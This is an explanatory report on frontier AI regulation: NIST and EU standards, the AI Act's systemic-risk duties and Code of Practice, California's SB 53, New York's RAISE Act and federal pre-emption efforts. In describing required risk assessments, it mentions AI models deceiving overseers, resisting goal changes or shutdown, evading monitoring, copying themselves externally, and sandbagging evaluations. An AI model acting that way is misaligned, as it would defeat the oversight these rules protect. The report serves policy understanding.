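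NIST organises its AI Risk Management Framework (2023) around four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A company using it assigns responsibility, describes the system and its setting, tests for the risks it has found, and decides what to do about them. The generative AI profile (2024) applies the framework to systems such as chatbots and lists twelve risks and more than 200 suggested actions. One of the risks, "human-AI configuration", includes over-reliance and emotional entanglement, so the profile is unusually relevant to companion apps.

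NIST's framework is voluntary and NIST does not certify anyone, but some legislators have given the framework legal weight. Under Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act of 2025, a company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the NIST profile or another recognised framework, which might include an ISO/IEC standard.

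European standards can have a stronger effect. A standard is harmonised if the Commission requested it and has published its reference in the Official Journal. A company that complies with a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities start by assuming that the company meets the duties the standard covers. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), from CEN-CENELEC, the two European bodies writing the standards, announced the first one for the AI Act in July 2026. It became harmonised on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

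EN 18286 supports Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. This requirement begins in December 2027 and would apply to the example app only if it counted as high-risk. The standard is for companies that provide AI systems, so it doesn't help model providers comply with Article 53. They still rely on the Code or on their own means of showing compliance.

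CEN and CENELEC are still working on other standards, including one on risk management. They are private associations, but their standards can in effect determine what the law requires of a company. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness about how these standards are drawn up, according to her office's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

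For the example app, ISO/IEC 42005 would be a sensible structure, and the firm could use the NIST profile to check for risks it has overlooked. Certification under ISO/IEC 42001 would be expensive for a small firm, which would learn little about its app from it. None of these standards sets a limit on bad replies to a child in crisis, so the firm has to set one itself, preferably before it sees the test results.

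### Records that describe a different version

Even if a developer follows a good standard, its record is useless if it describes the wrong version of the product. Some model providers already make it hard to tell which version a document covers. The Commission lets a provider use one summary for several models only if the contents would be identical. Yet the AI Accountability Lab found that Google had published single summaries for whole families of models, despite significant differences in how it had trained them. OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it was unclear whether the Luna summary was meant to cover both. Many providers named Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, without saying which of its dated editions they had used.

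The example app's maker could easily make the same kind of mistake. Suppose the model's developer releases an improved version and updates its documentation, while the app still runs on the old version. If the app's maker files the new documentation with its assessment, it may accurately describe a model that none of the app's users talk to. The maker might also test the app in March, rewrite the companion's personality in April, and release the app in May with the March test results.

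The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires the documentation for a high-risk system to give the system's version and how it relates to earlier ones. The example app's maker could do the same with little effort by recording, with every test, the exact model file, the fine-tuning data, the written instructions, the filter and the memory settings. It can identify the model file by its hash, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters them. A company that rents access to a model never holds the file, so it can't compute a hash. It should ask the provider for a fixed version number and for notice before changing anything that number covers.

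## Assessing systemic risk before releasing an advanced model in the EU

Article 55 of the AI Act gives a company that trains a model with systemic risk four duties in addition to documentation (*Article 55*, online copy by the non-profit Future of Life Institute). The company must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. It must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, along with their sources. It must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. It must also keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure.

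Article 55 doesn't specify which risks to assess or how much risk is too much. The Code of Practice lists the risks in its safety and security chapter but largely leaves providers to decide how much is acceptable. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the whole chapter, which has ten commitments and four appendices. None of it applies to the example app, because the app's model is below the systemic-risk threshold.

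### Signing the Code or complying another way

The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The Code is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive proof of compliance. Under Article 55, only compliance with a harmonised standard gives providers a presumption of conformity, and they may rely on a code only until such a standard is published.

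In September 2026, the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only this chapter. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek were not on the list. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported that Meta had already announced it would not sign.

Not every signatory has a model with systemic risk, because the European Commission lets other providers sign the chapter too. The independent experts who chaired the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. In a statement alongside the Code, they warned that hundreds of models might pass 10^25 FLOP within a few years, and urged the Commission to raise the threshold or make it easier to contest.

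Neither Article 55 nor the Code has a template for the "alternative adequate means of compliance" that a non-signatory must show. In practice, the AI Office seems to judge non-signatories against the Code. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office expected companies to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". If Mätzler is right, a company gains little by refusing to sign, because it still has to match the Code's contents and also explain how its own method does so.

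### Writing the Framework

A signatory starts with its Framework, the standing document on how it assesses and limits systemic risk across all its models. The Framework describes the company's assessment process, its criteria for accepting or rejecting a risk, and the safeguards it would need at each level of risk. The company also estimates in the Framework when one of its models will pass the highest risk level any of them has reached so far. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, but the company must state its assumptions.

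The company also chooses "trigger points" during development for quick, often automated tests. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from an organisation that evaluates AI models, suggests testing at every doubling of effective compute (computation adjusted for better algorithms), after each later phase of training, and before giving the model new tools. These tests needn't meet the standards of the full assessment. They are meant to detect growing danger months before the planned release, when staff may already be using the model.

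The Framework must also name who is responsible. One part of the organisation oversees the management of systemic risk, another owns the risk, others support and monitor the work, and somebody provides assurance that the process is adequate. A company can satisfy this part of the Code by following a suggested structure, in which the executive who monitors risk, perhaps a chief risk officer, must not also run research or product development. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report published in October 2026, focuses on how to divide these responsibilities because this area most needed clarification, and it includes a detailed checklist.

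### Finding the risks

The provider carries out a full assessment at least once before release. It identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. It may reuse parts of an earlier assessment that still fit the model.

Every full assessment must cover four risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN).** The model could help somebody cause an attack or accident, either by making it feasible for people who lacked the skills or by increasing the damage a capable group could do.
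- **Loss of control.** People could lose the ability to direct, modify or shut down the model reliably, for example because it deceives them or resists changes to its goals.
- **Cyber offence.** The model could enable large, sophisticated attacks on computer systems, for instance by finding and exploiting flaws automatically.
- **Harmful manipulation.** Somebody could use the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

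The provider then looks for other systemic risks. Appendix 1 of the chapter lists five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Its examples include major accidents, damage to democratic processes, sexual images of children, harm to non-human welfare and the concentration of power. Public mental health is also listed, which leaves open whether emotional dependence on a chatbot could be a systemic risk.

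A risk from this longer list is systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through products built on the model. Other features strengthen the case, such as harm that happens too quickly for safeguards to keep up or is hard to reverse. The provider also considers the sources of the risk, which the Code divides into what the model can do, what it tends to do, and the circumstances of its release. If a model can deceive people but rarely does so unprompted, the danger depends more on who gets access to it.

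For each risk, the provider writes one or more scenarios describing how the harm could happen. The Code doesn't specify how many scenarios are needed or how detailed they must be. The provider designs its later tests around these scenarios, so it is unlikely to test for a kind of misuse it never imagined.

### Testing the model

Before testing the model, the provider gathers information from research, incident databases, expert interviews, reviews of the training data and, where useful, surveys of people the model might affect. It uses this information to design its evaluations, which may be question sets, simulated tasks, attempts to break the safeguards, or studies of how much better people perform a dangerous task with the model's help. Some of the testing has to be open-ended so that evaluators have a chance of finding behaviour nobody predicted.

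The provider then models the risk by tracing the steps from the model's abilities to the harm, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm is. The estimate can be numerical, such as a percentage range combined with a range of damage in euros, or as loose as "moderate", or "unlikely" combined with "high impact". Two companies could therefore publish estimates of the same risk that aren't comparable.

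The rules on test quality are stricter. An evaluation must have internal validity, meaning that its result is accurate under the test conditions. This usually requires a large enough sample and repeated runs. It must also have external validity, meaning that its result is a fair guide to what happens outside the test. Other researchers must be able to reproduce the evaluation.

Testers must make a serious effort to bring out the model's full abilities (elicitation). A model may perform badly only because they gave it poor instructions or too little computing time. They must match the skill of the people likely to misuse the model and reproduce the conditions in which it will be used in products. A laboratory that expects companion apps to build on its model should therefore test it with a persona and a long memory. Testers must also minimise the chance of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately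 performs badly on a test.

Evaluators also can't tell from a score whether a model that refused a dangerous task was unable to do it or only unwilling. One solution is to count refusals as successes, which treats the model as capable of any task it declines. According to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (2026), OpenAI did this in its system card for GPT-6 Astra, the public report on that model's tests. This may overstate what the model can do, but in a safety test that is better than understating it. Another solution, which the Code encourages, is to give evaluators the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, if one exists.

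Evaluators need enough time and suitable experience. According to the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods, and suitable evaluators include people with a relevant PhD or three years' work in the field. Evaluators may also need to see the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it produces before an answer. If the provider's case for release depends on a safeguard, evaluators must attack that safeguard too.

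### External evaluators and exempt models

Besides testing the model itself, the provider must have qualified outside evaluators test it for each systemic risk before release. These evaluators must not depend on the provider financially, operationally or through its management. The provider must give them adequate access and time, and can't store or analyse what they type into the model without their permission.

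The rule has two exceptions. The first applies when a provider has looked early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint any. It can then proceed without an outside evaluation, but must treat the lack of one as extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

The other exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the provider has already assessed. The new model must raise no materially different risk scenarios, score no higher than the old one on tests of general and dangerous abilities, and have no known difference that would materially increase the risk. Small gains in ability are allowed if they leave the risk materially unchanged. This saves a company from repeating the full assessment for a cheaper, smaller version of its main model. One weakness is that a model on the market before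 the Code appeared in July 2025 can serve as the safe reference without having gone through the Code's process, as long as the provider understands it well and has no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. This should matter less as new models become more capable than those of early 2025.

The Code doesn't require a provider to use any particular evaluator. Martino Lena points out that Anthropic did not give the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, access to its model Mythos 5.1 before release. That would not in itself breach the Code if other qualified outside evaluators had tested the model.

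The AI Office has begun to define who qualifies as an independent external evaluator. In July 2026, it presented a system for scoring evaluators' skills and independence to experts from 19 organisations, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The experts asked for clarification of the criteria for financial and management independence, which are awkward because the company being tested often pays the evaluator. The AI Office plans another workshop for January 2027 on "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who get employee-like access to a company's staff, documents and unreleased models over a long period, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants*. The AI Office is asking how much these evaluators should be free to publish, and on what grounds a provider could redact or delay their reports.

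### Deciding how much risk to accept

Before releasing the model, the provider must compare the results with its own acceptance criteria. For each of the four compulsory risks, these criteria must include risk tiers, levels defined by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a level the model has not yet reached, so that the provider has decided in advance what would count as more dangerous. For other systemic risks, the provider may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

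In METR's template, a model reaches the example tier for cyber offence if, half the time, it can solve hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company would need security strong enough to stop most attackers from stealing it. Before releasing it, the company would have to check the identity of customers who want its advanced hacking abilities. METR notes that these safeguards might not be sufficient and that companies are free to choose others.

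The provider must also leave a safety margin that allows for tests that failed to bring out the model's full abilities, improvements after the assessment, and users who get around the safeguards. The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate" but gives no formula for its size.

If the risk is still too high, the provider can't proceed until it has reduced the risk. It may retrain the model to refuse certain requests, filter inputs and outputs, or open access in stages. It may have to restrict or cancel the release. After each round of safeguards, the provider must identify and analyse the risks again and decide whether to proceed.

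Security against theft is part of the same decision because a thief could remove the model's safeguards. The provider must plan for attackers at least as capable as a team of about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. It must also guard against threats from its own staff and against the model copying itself to outside systems. A model is exempt from these security requirements if it is less capable than one anyone can already download.

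OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly summarizes the Framework the company uses for the EU, and also serves as its safety framework under Californian law. It sets out tiers for three of the four risks that providers must assess.

| Risk | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Gives help comparable to public sources, or material help with known attack methods | Lets small organisations scale up attacks, for example by automating them against reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or plans and carries out novel attacks from a general goal |
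| CBRN | Adds little to a search engine, or gives experts minor help | Gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the full production of a biological threat through connected equipment |
| Loss of control | Completes complex tasks below expert level and deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted tests | Matches experts on long, complex tasks and reliably evades several kinds of detection | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can't rule out that it is evading control |
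| Harmful manipulation | None given | None given | None given |

OpenAI runs tests with warning scores set in advance, then weighs the results with other evidence, such as expert attempts to break the model, to make what it calls a holistic judgment. It builds in some safety margin by treating the abilities found in a single round of testing as a minimum, and it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule that out. But the public document doesn't give the warning scores, so an outsider can't check how the tiers are measured.

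OpenAI's approach to harmful manipulation, in the last row of the table, is harder to reconcile with the Code. The Code requires tiers, evaluations and an estimate for all four risks, and its exception for risks that don't suit tiers expressly excludes these four. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and thinks monitoring after release may address the risk better than testing beforehand. That view is reasonable, because an influence campaign shows up in patterns across many accounts that no test of a single model would reveal. The full version that OpenAI must give the AI Office may go further than the summary.

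OpenAI's wording is also looser than the Code's on outside testing. OpenAI says it "may" seek input from external experts, who could include independent evaluators. Under the Code, a provider that doesn't use independent evaluators has to justify this in the Model Report.

Other companies' written policies go further on manipulation. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists it among the risks the company assesses under its Frontier Compliance Framework, although the thresholds in Anthropic's older safety policy don't cover it. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* includes a capability level for manipulation. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), a model reaches that level if someone could misuse it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts". This is roughly a tier,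 but a company applying it still has to decide what counts as "substantially".

### From the training plan to the Model Report

The provider must confirm its Framework, meaning obtain the necessary internal approvals, by four weeks after it notifies the Commission of the model or two weeks before release, whichever comes first. Suppose a laboratory works out on 1 March 2027 that a planned training run will exceed 10^25 FLOP, and wants to release the model on 1 September.

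| Latest date | What the laboratory must have done |
|---|---|
| 15 March 2027 | Notified the Commission |
| 12 April 2027 | Confirmed its Framework |
| 19 April 2027 | Given the AI Office the unredacted Framework, within five business days of confirming it |
| 1 September 2027 | Finished the full assessment, released the model and submitted the Model Report |
| 22 September 2027 | Submitted the full Model Report, if it qualified for the 15-business-day extension |
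| 1 March 2028 | Submitted an updated Model Report, if the model is still among its most capable and no exception applies |

The two-week limit would fall on 18 August, long after the Framework was due. The limit matters more to a company that discovers late that its model has passed the threshold. If that company notified the Commission a week before a planned release, it would have to postpone the release unless it already had a confirmed Framework.

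External testing also has to start early. If the laboratory has to hold a public call for evaluators and then give them the usual 20 business days, the two steps take eight weeks. It would have to open the call by early July, and even that date leaves no time to act on the results.

The Model Report records one model's assessment. The provider describes the model and how it intends the model to behave, including the system prompt, which is the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation starts. The provider also explains in detail why the risks are acceptable, how large the safety margins are, and what would invalidate that explanation. The report also covers how the provider decided to release the model and whether outsiders influenced the decision.

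To support that decision, the provider also includes all the evaluation results that matter for understanding the risks, and compares the risks with and without safeguards. For each relevant evaluation, it adds at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs. Random selection lets the AI Office see ordinary results as well as the ones that suit the company. The provider attaches any available reports from external evaluators, as far as confidentiality permits, and outlines how it expects to develop the model over the next six months.

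The AI Office must have the report by the time the model goes on the market, but it doesn't have to approve the report or even have read it by then. A provider can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith and the provider sends an interim version straight away. The interim version contains the reasons for release and any changes in the wider risk landscape, but it doesn't have to include the test results. The public could therefore use a model for three weeks before the AI Office saw its test results.

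A provider has to publish summaries of its Framework and Model Report only as far as necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and it may remove sensitive material. OpenAI also publishes system cards when it launches models.

### Assessing one risk, harmful manipulation

The following assessment, including its numbers, is invented but follows the Code's steps. A laboratory is preparing to release a general-purpose model to the public and to other companies.

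The laboratory begins with a scenario in which a political group opens thousands of accounts before a national referendum and has the model pose as an ordinary citizen in private conversations with voters. The model adapts its arguments to what each person reveals. Based on past influence campaigns and interviews with election officials, the laboratory estimates that a well-funded group could hold 200,000 such conversations.

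It then needs to know how persuasive the model is. Google DeepMind (2026) has published a suitable three-phase design. First, researchers recruit participants and record their attitudes. Next, they randomly assign each participant to one of three groups. One group uses no AI, one talks to a model explicitly instructed to steer them, and one talks to a model without that instruction. Finally, researchers measure attitudes again, observe how participants behave, and explain the experiment to them. The design measures how well manipulation works (efficacy) and how readily the model attempts it (propensity).

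The laboratory recruits 3,000 people for a mock referendum and divides them into three groups of 1,000. Among those who read ordinary campaign leaflets, 4% switch sides, compared with 9% of those who talk to a model instructed to persuade them. The difference is 5 percentage points, with a statistical uncertainty of about 2 points either way. External evaluators repeat the study and get a similar result.

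In the laboratory's Framework, the second tier starts at an advantage of 3 points, the third at 8 and the fourth at 15. The measured result falls in the second tier. But the true advantage could be 7 points, and the laboratory adds another 2 because users may find better instructions than its testers did. The total is 9 points, so the laboratory treats the model as a third-tier model. The Code requires at least one tier that the model has not reached, and the fourth meets this requirement.

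For a third-tier model, the Framework allows release only if no foreseeable campaign would change the minds of more than 1,000 voters. The table shows the calculation at each round, using the 9-point advantage.

| Round | Conversations attempted | Share that gets past the safeguards | Conversations completed | Voters who switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 200,000 | All | 200,000 | 18,000 |
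| Safeguards as tested | 200,000 | 1 in 20 | 10,000 | 900 |
| Safeguards with a safety margin | 200,000 | 1 in 10 | 20,000 | 1,800 |
| Same margin, with tighter account limits | 100,000 | 1 in 10 | 10,000 | 900 |

The laboratory first trains the model to refuse covert campaigning and adds software to detect linked accounts. When testers pose as campaigners, one conversation in 20 gets through. This would meet the limit of 1,000, but real campaigners will have longer to look for gaps. The laboratory therefore assumes that one in ten will get through, which puts the estimate above the limit again. It then restricts how many conversations new accounts can hold, which halves the largest campaign it thinks possible and lowers the estimate to 900.

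The company can now accept this risk, but it must still judge the other risks and the overall risk before releasing the model. In the Model Report, it explains the calculation and states when it would no longer hold, for instance if the company relaxed the account limits or found that more than one conversation in ten got past the safeguards.

This calculation is less reliable than it looks. People in an experiment may change their minds more easily than voters in a real election, whose friends, newspapers and party loyalties can draw them back to their original views. On the other hand, the experiment tested only one conversation, and the repeated conversations in the scenario could have a larger effect. A critic could reasonably demand a larger margin, and the model would then fail.

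### Who decides what is acceptable

The laboratory set the limit of 1,000 voters itself. A competitor with a limit of 10,000 could release the same model without tightening its account limits, and the Code contains no figure that the AI Office could use to declare 10,000 too high. Providers also choose the scenarios, most of the tests and the size of the safety margin, and they have a commercial interest in releasing their models.

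Martino Lena argues that many of these choices are value judgments that companies present as technical ones. One example is OpenAI's decision to release GPT-6 Astra even though the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. OpenAI treated the model's underlying alignment, roughly its tendency to behave as intended, as the main safeguard, and said it would not accept a further loss of monitorability. Even with better measurements of that loss, a company would still have to decide how much to tolerate. Lena accepts that such decisions may be defensible, but argues that nobody can challenge them properly unless companies disclose them as decisions. She proposes that the AI Office maintain a public list of the points at which providers have to explain their judgment.

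The drafters' statement doesn't answer this objection directly, though it refers to difficult trade-offs and legal constraints. It calls the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world and a starting point for global standards. The drafters also wanted regular reviews, perhaps every two years, and an AI safety unit of 100 people at the Commission. The chapter itself suggests a fuller defence. It describes the search for effective safety methods as "an evolving challenge", and a fixed limit written in 2025 might by now be badly out of date. Providers must also use state-of-the-art methods and justify their criteria to the AI Office, so they can't pick a convenient number without explaining it.

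The Code already provides part of what Martino Lena wants. Signatories must keep track of the "key decisions" in their assessments and give them to the AI Office on request. But the AI Office has to know what to ask for, and the company decides which decisions were key. A public list would help with both problems and make it easier to compare providers. It still wouldn't settle whether the right limit is 1,000 voters or 10,000, which under the Code the provider decides first.

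## Publishing safety frameworks and release reports under US state law

California and New York also let developers decide how much risk to accept, but require the largest ones to publish how they decide. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

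Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to change it. She objected that the original would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The amended act is very similar to SB 53, though Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes a few important differences.

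### Who the laws cover

SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to "frontier models", which are broadly capable models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. Later fine-tuning and other training count towards the total. If a laboratory uses 8 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 3 × 10^25 to improve its reasoning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the law applies.

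A frontier developer is a company that has trained or begun to train a frontier model. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply only to large developers. The New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act uses the same figures. The act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities.

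The example app's model took about a sixteenth of the computation needed to reach the threshold. Even if the firm switched to a model above the threshold, it would probably not become a frontier developer, because the definition refers to the computing power the company itself used.

### The published framework

A large frontier developer must write a "frontier AI framework" for managing catastrophic risk, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework must explain how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which safeguards it applies, and how it reviews both before deciding to release a model. It must also cover the use of outside evaluators, protection of unreleased models against theft, incident response, and the risks of using models inside the company. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is one example.

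Neither state sets the thresholds or safeguards. California requires the company to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. New York's wording should make it harder to comply with only a page of general principles.

Because a company must comply with its own framework, it breaks the law if it promises not to release a model above a certain level without a particular safeguard and then releases one anyway. This gives companies a reason to promise little. A company can also change its framework, and has 30 days to publish a material change with a justification. It could therefore weaken a commitment, release a model under the weaker commitment, and publish the change a few weeks later.

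### The report at release

Any frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, its languages and types of output, its intended uses, and any restrictions on its use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, state how far outside evaluators took part, and describe what else they did to follow their framework. A system card that contains all this information meets the requirement.

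"Deploying" a model means making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A laboratory can therefore send a model to outside testers without publishing a report, but not to a first group of ordinary customers. Internal use doesn't require a report either, but large developers send the state confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use, normally every three months. These go to the Office of Emergency Services in California and to a new office within the Department of Financial Services in New York.

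Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

Nobody outside the company has to check the assessment. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual independent audits from 2030 (CalMatters, *SB 53*, 2025), but the enacted law does not require them. New York's legislators also left out audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

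### What counts as catastrophic

Both laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
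- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something else without it that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that is already public in much the same form. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

Suppose a chatbot built on a frontier model encourages a 15-year-old's suicidal thoughts over several months, and the child dies. One death is far below the threshold. Sixty such deaths in separate homes over a year would exceed it but probably not count as a single incident. Neither law defines that term, so a lawyer might argue that one faulty update that harmed many users at once was a single incident. The model would still have to do something on the list. The closest item is unsupervised conduct that would be murder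 or assault if a human did it, and it is doubtful that encouraging somebody to harm themselves fits.

A developer can therefore comply with both laws without examining how its chatbot affects vulnerable users' mental health. The ban on false or misleading statements doesn't require this either, because it covers only statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about compliance with their frameworks. California deals with emotional harm in its companion-chatbot statutes.

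### Penalties and whistleblowers

In California, a large developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish a required document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report a serious incident on time or breaking its own framework. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the state attorney general can sue for these penalties. A million dollars is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any large frontier developer. The penalty clauses don't cover smaller frontier developers, so a start-up that released a frontier model without a transparency report would break the law but face no fine under them.

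SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates on what they have done about a report. If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to the company's action against them, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure. An employee worried that a chatbot is making teenagers dependent on it would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

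New York has one requirement that resembles a licence. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the new office's costs. But the statement only has to include the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, plus whatever else the office prescribes, and the statute sets no standard for how safe the model must be. A company that files nothing faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

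### Comparison with the EU

| Question | California and New York | EU |
|---|---|---|
| What must the developer assess? | Catastrophic risks, as defined above | Weapons, cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation and any other systemic risks |
| Who sees the result? | The public gets a summary; the state separately gets summaries on internal use | The AI Office gets the Model Report; the public gets a summary only where necessary |
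| Can an authority stop the release? | Neither law gives a power to block a model because of its risks | No approval needed beforehand, but the Commission can later ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model |

The EU column combines the AI Act with the Code of Practice. Under the Code, the provider must hold back a model whose risks are unacceptable. In California and New York, a developer has this duty only if its own framework includes it.

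The state laws give the public more information than the EU does, but they give regulators much less. Unlike the AI Office, California's attorney general starts with the same published summary as everyone else, and would probably need a whistleblower or a lawsuit to discover that the summary was misleading. New York's office could narrow this gap, because it may write rules that require further reporting.

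### Federal attempts to override state laws

The US Congress can override state laws, which is known as pre-emption, and President Donald Trump has pressed it to do this for AI. In December 2025 he signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a federal law to replace them, except those on child safety.

An executive order can't repeal a state statute. The privacy group EPIC argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, and has contested every federal move towards pre-emption since that December, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order doesn't seem to have deterred legislators, as ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI six months later.

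The White House followed with a proposal to Congress in March 2026. The proposal argued that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that affects foreign policy and national security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. States would keep "laws of general applicability", including laws that protect children. That exception may not cover a statute such as Adam's Law, which protects children but applies only to chatbots.

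Members of Congress have since produced several versions:

- **Great American AI Act (June 2026).** Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a three-year override of state laws on developing models, but not of laws on using or deploying them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that it could pre-empt the states' frontier-developer laws.
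- **FRONTIER Act (July 2026).** The same sponsors introduced a reworked bill that would require the largest developers to publish frameworks, undergo independent audits and report incidents to a new Commerce Department official. They had narrowed the pre-emption after seven weeks of comments, according to a press release on Capitol Releases.
- **Senate draft (September 2026).** Negotiators discussed a duty to design models so as to prevent catastrophic risks, a federal power to block unsafe models, and an override of state AI laws. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, noted that no text had been published.

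None of these had become law by mid-November. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The Senate talks stalled later that month. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, said the only time left to take up a bill was the session between the November election and the new Congress (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

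Democrats then won control of the next Senate. In a letter to the candidates for majority leader, the Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026) called for outside evaluation of models and clear rules to hold AI companies accountable. But any new bill must survive a presidential veto. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) sees this as a reason to agree on light federal rules.

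Supporters of pre-emption say that developers need one standard. Representative Scott Peters contrasts the bill with "a fifty-state patchwork" in the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Trahan argues that Congress would spread the best state rules rather than abolish them. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) describes the June draft as raising leading state laws on transparency, audits and whistleblowers to national standards.

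Critics answer that states would lose the power to set stricter rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that the FRONTIER Act's pre-emption never expires and that developers would still make the initial decision to release a dangerous model, though it credits the bill with giving the government a way to halt deployment. The Institute for Law & AI thought Congress should not pass the June draft as written, but would welcome a similar law with narrower pre-emption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

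The patchwork argument is weak for the two laws described here, because New York rewrote its act to match California's. Their incident deadlines differ (15 days in California, 72 hours in New York), but both states can let developers meet an equivalent federal reporting rule instead. The argument will get stronger if other states diverge. Illinois has passed its own frontier-model bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Companion-chatbot laws already vary much more between states, but the June draft would probably have left most of them in force because they regulate how companies offer a product.

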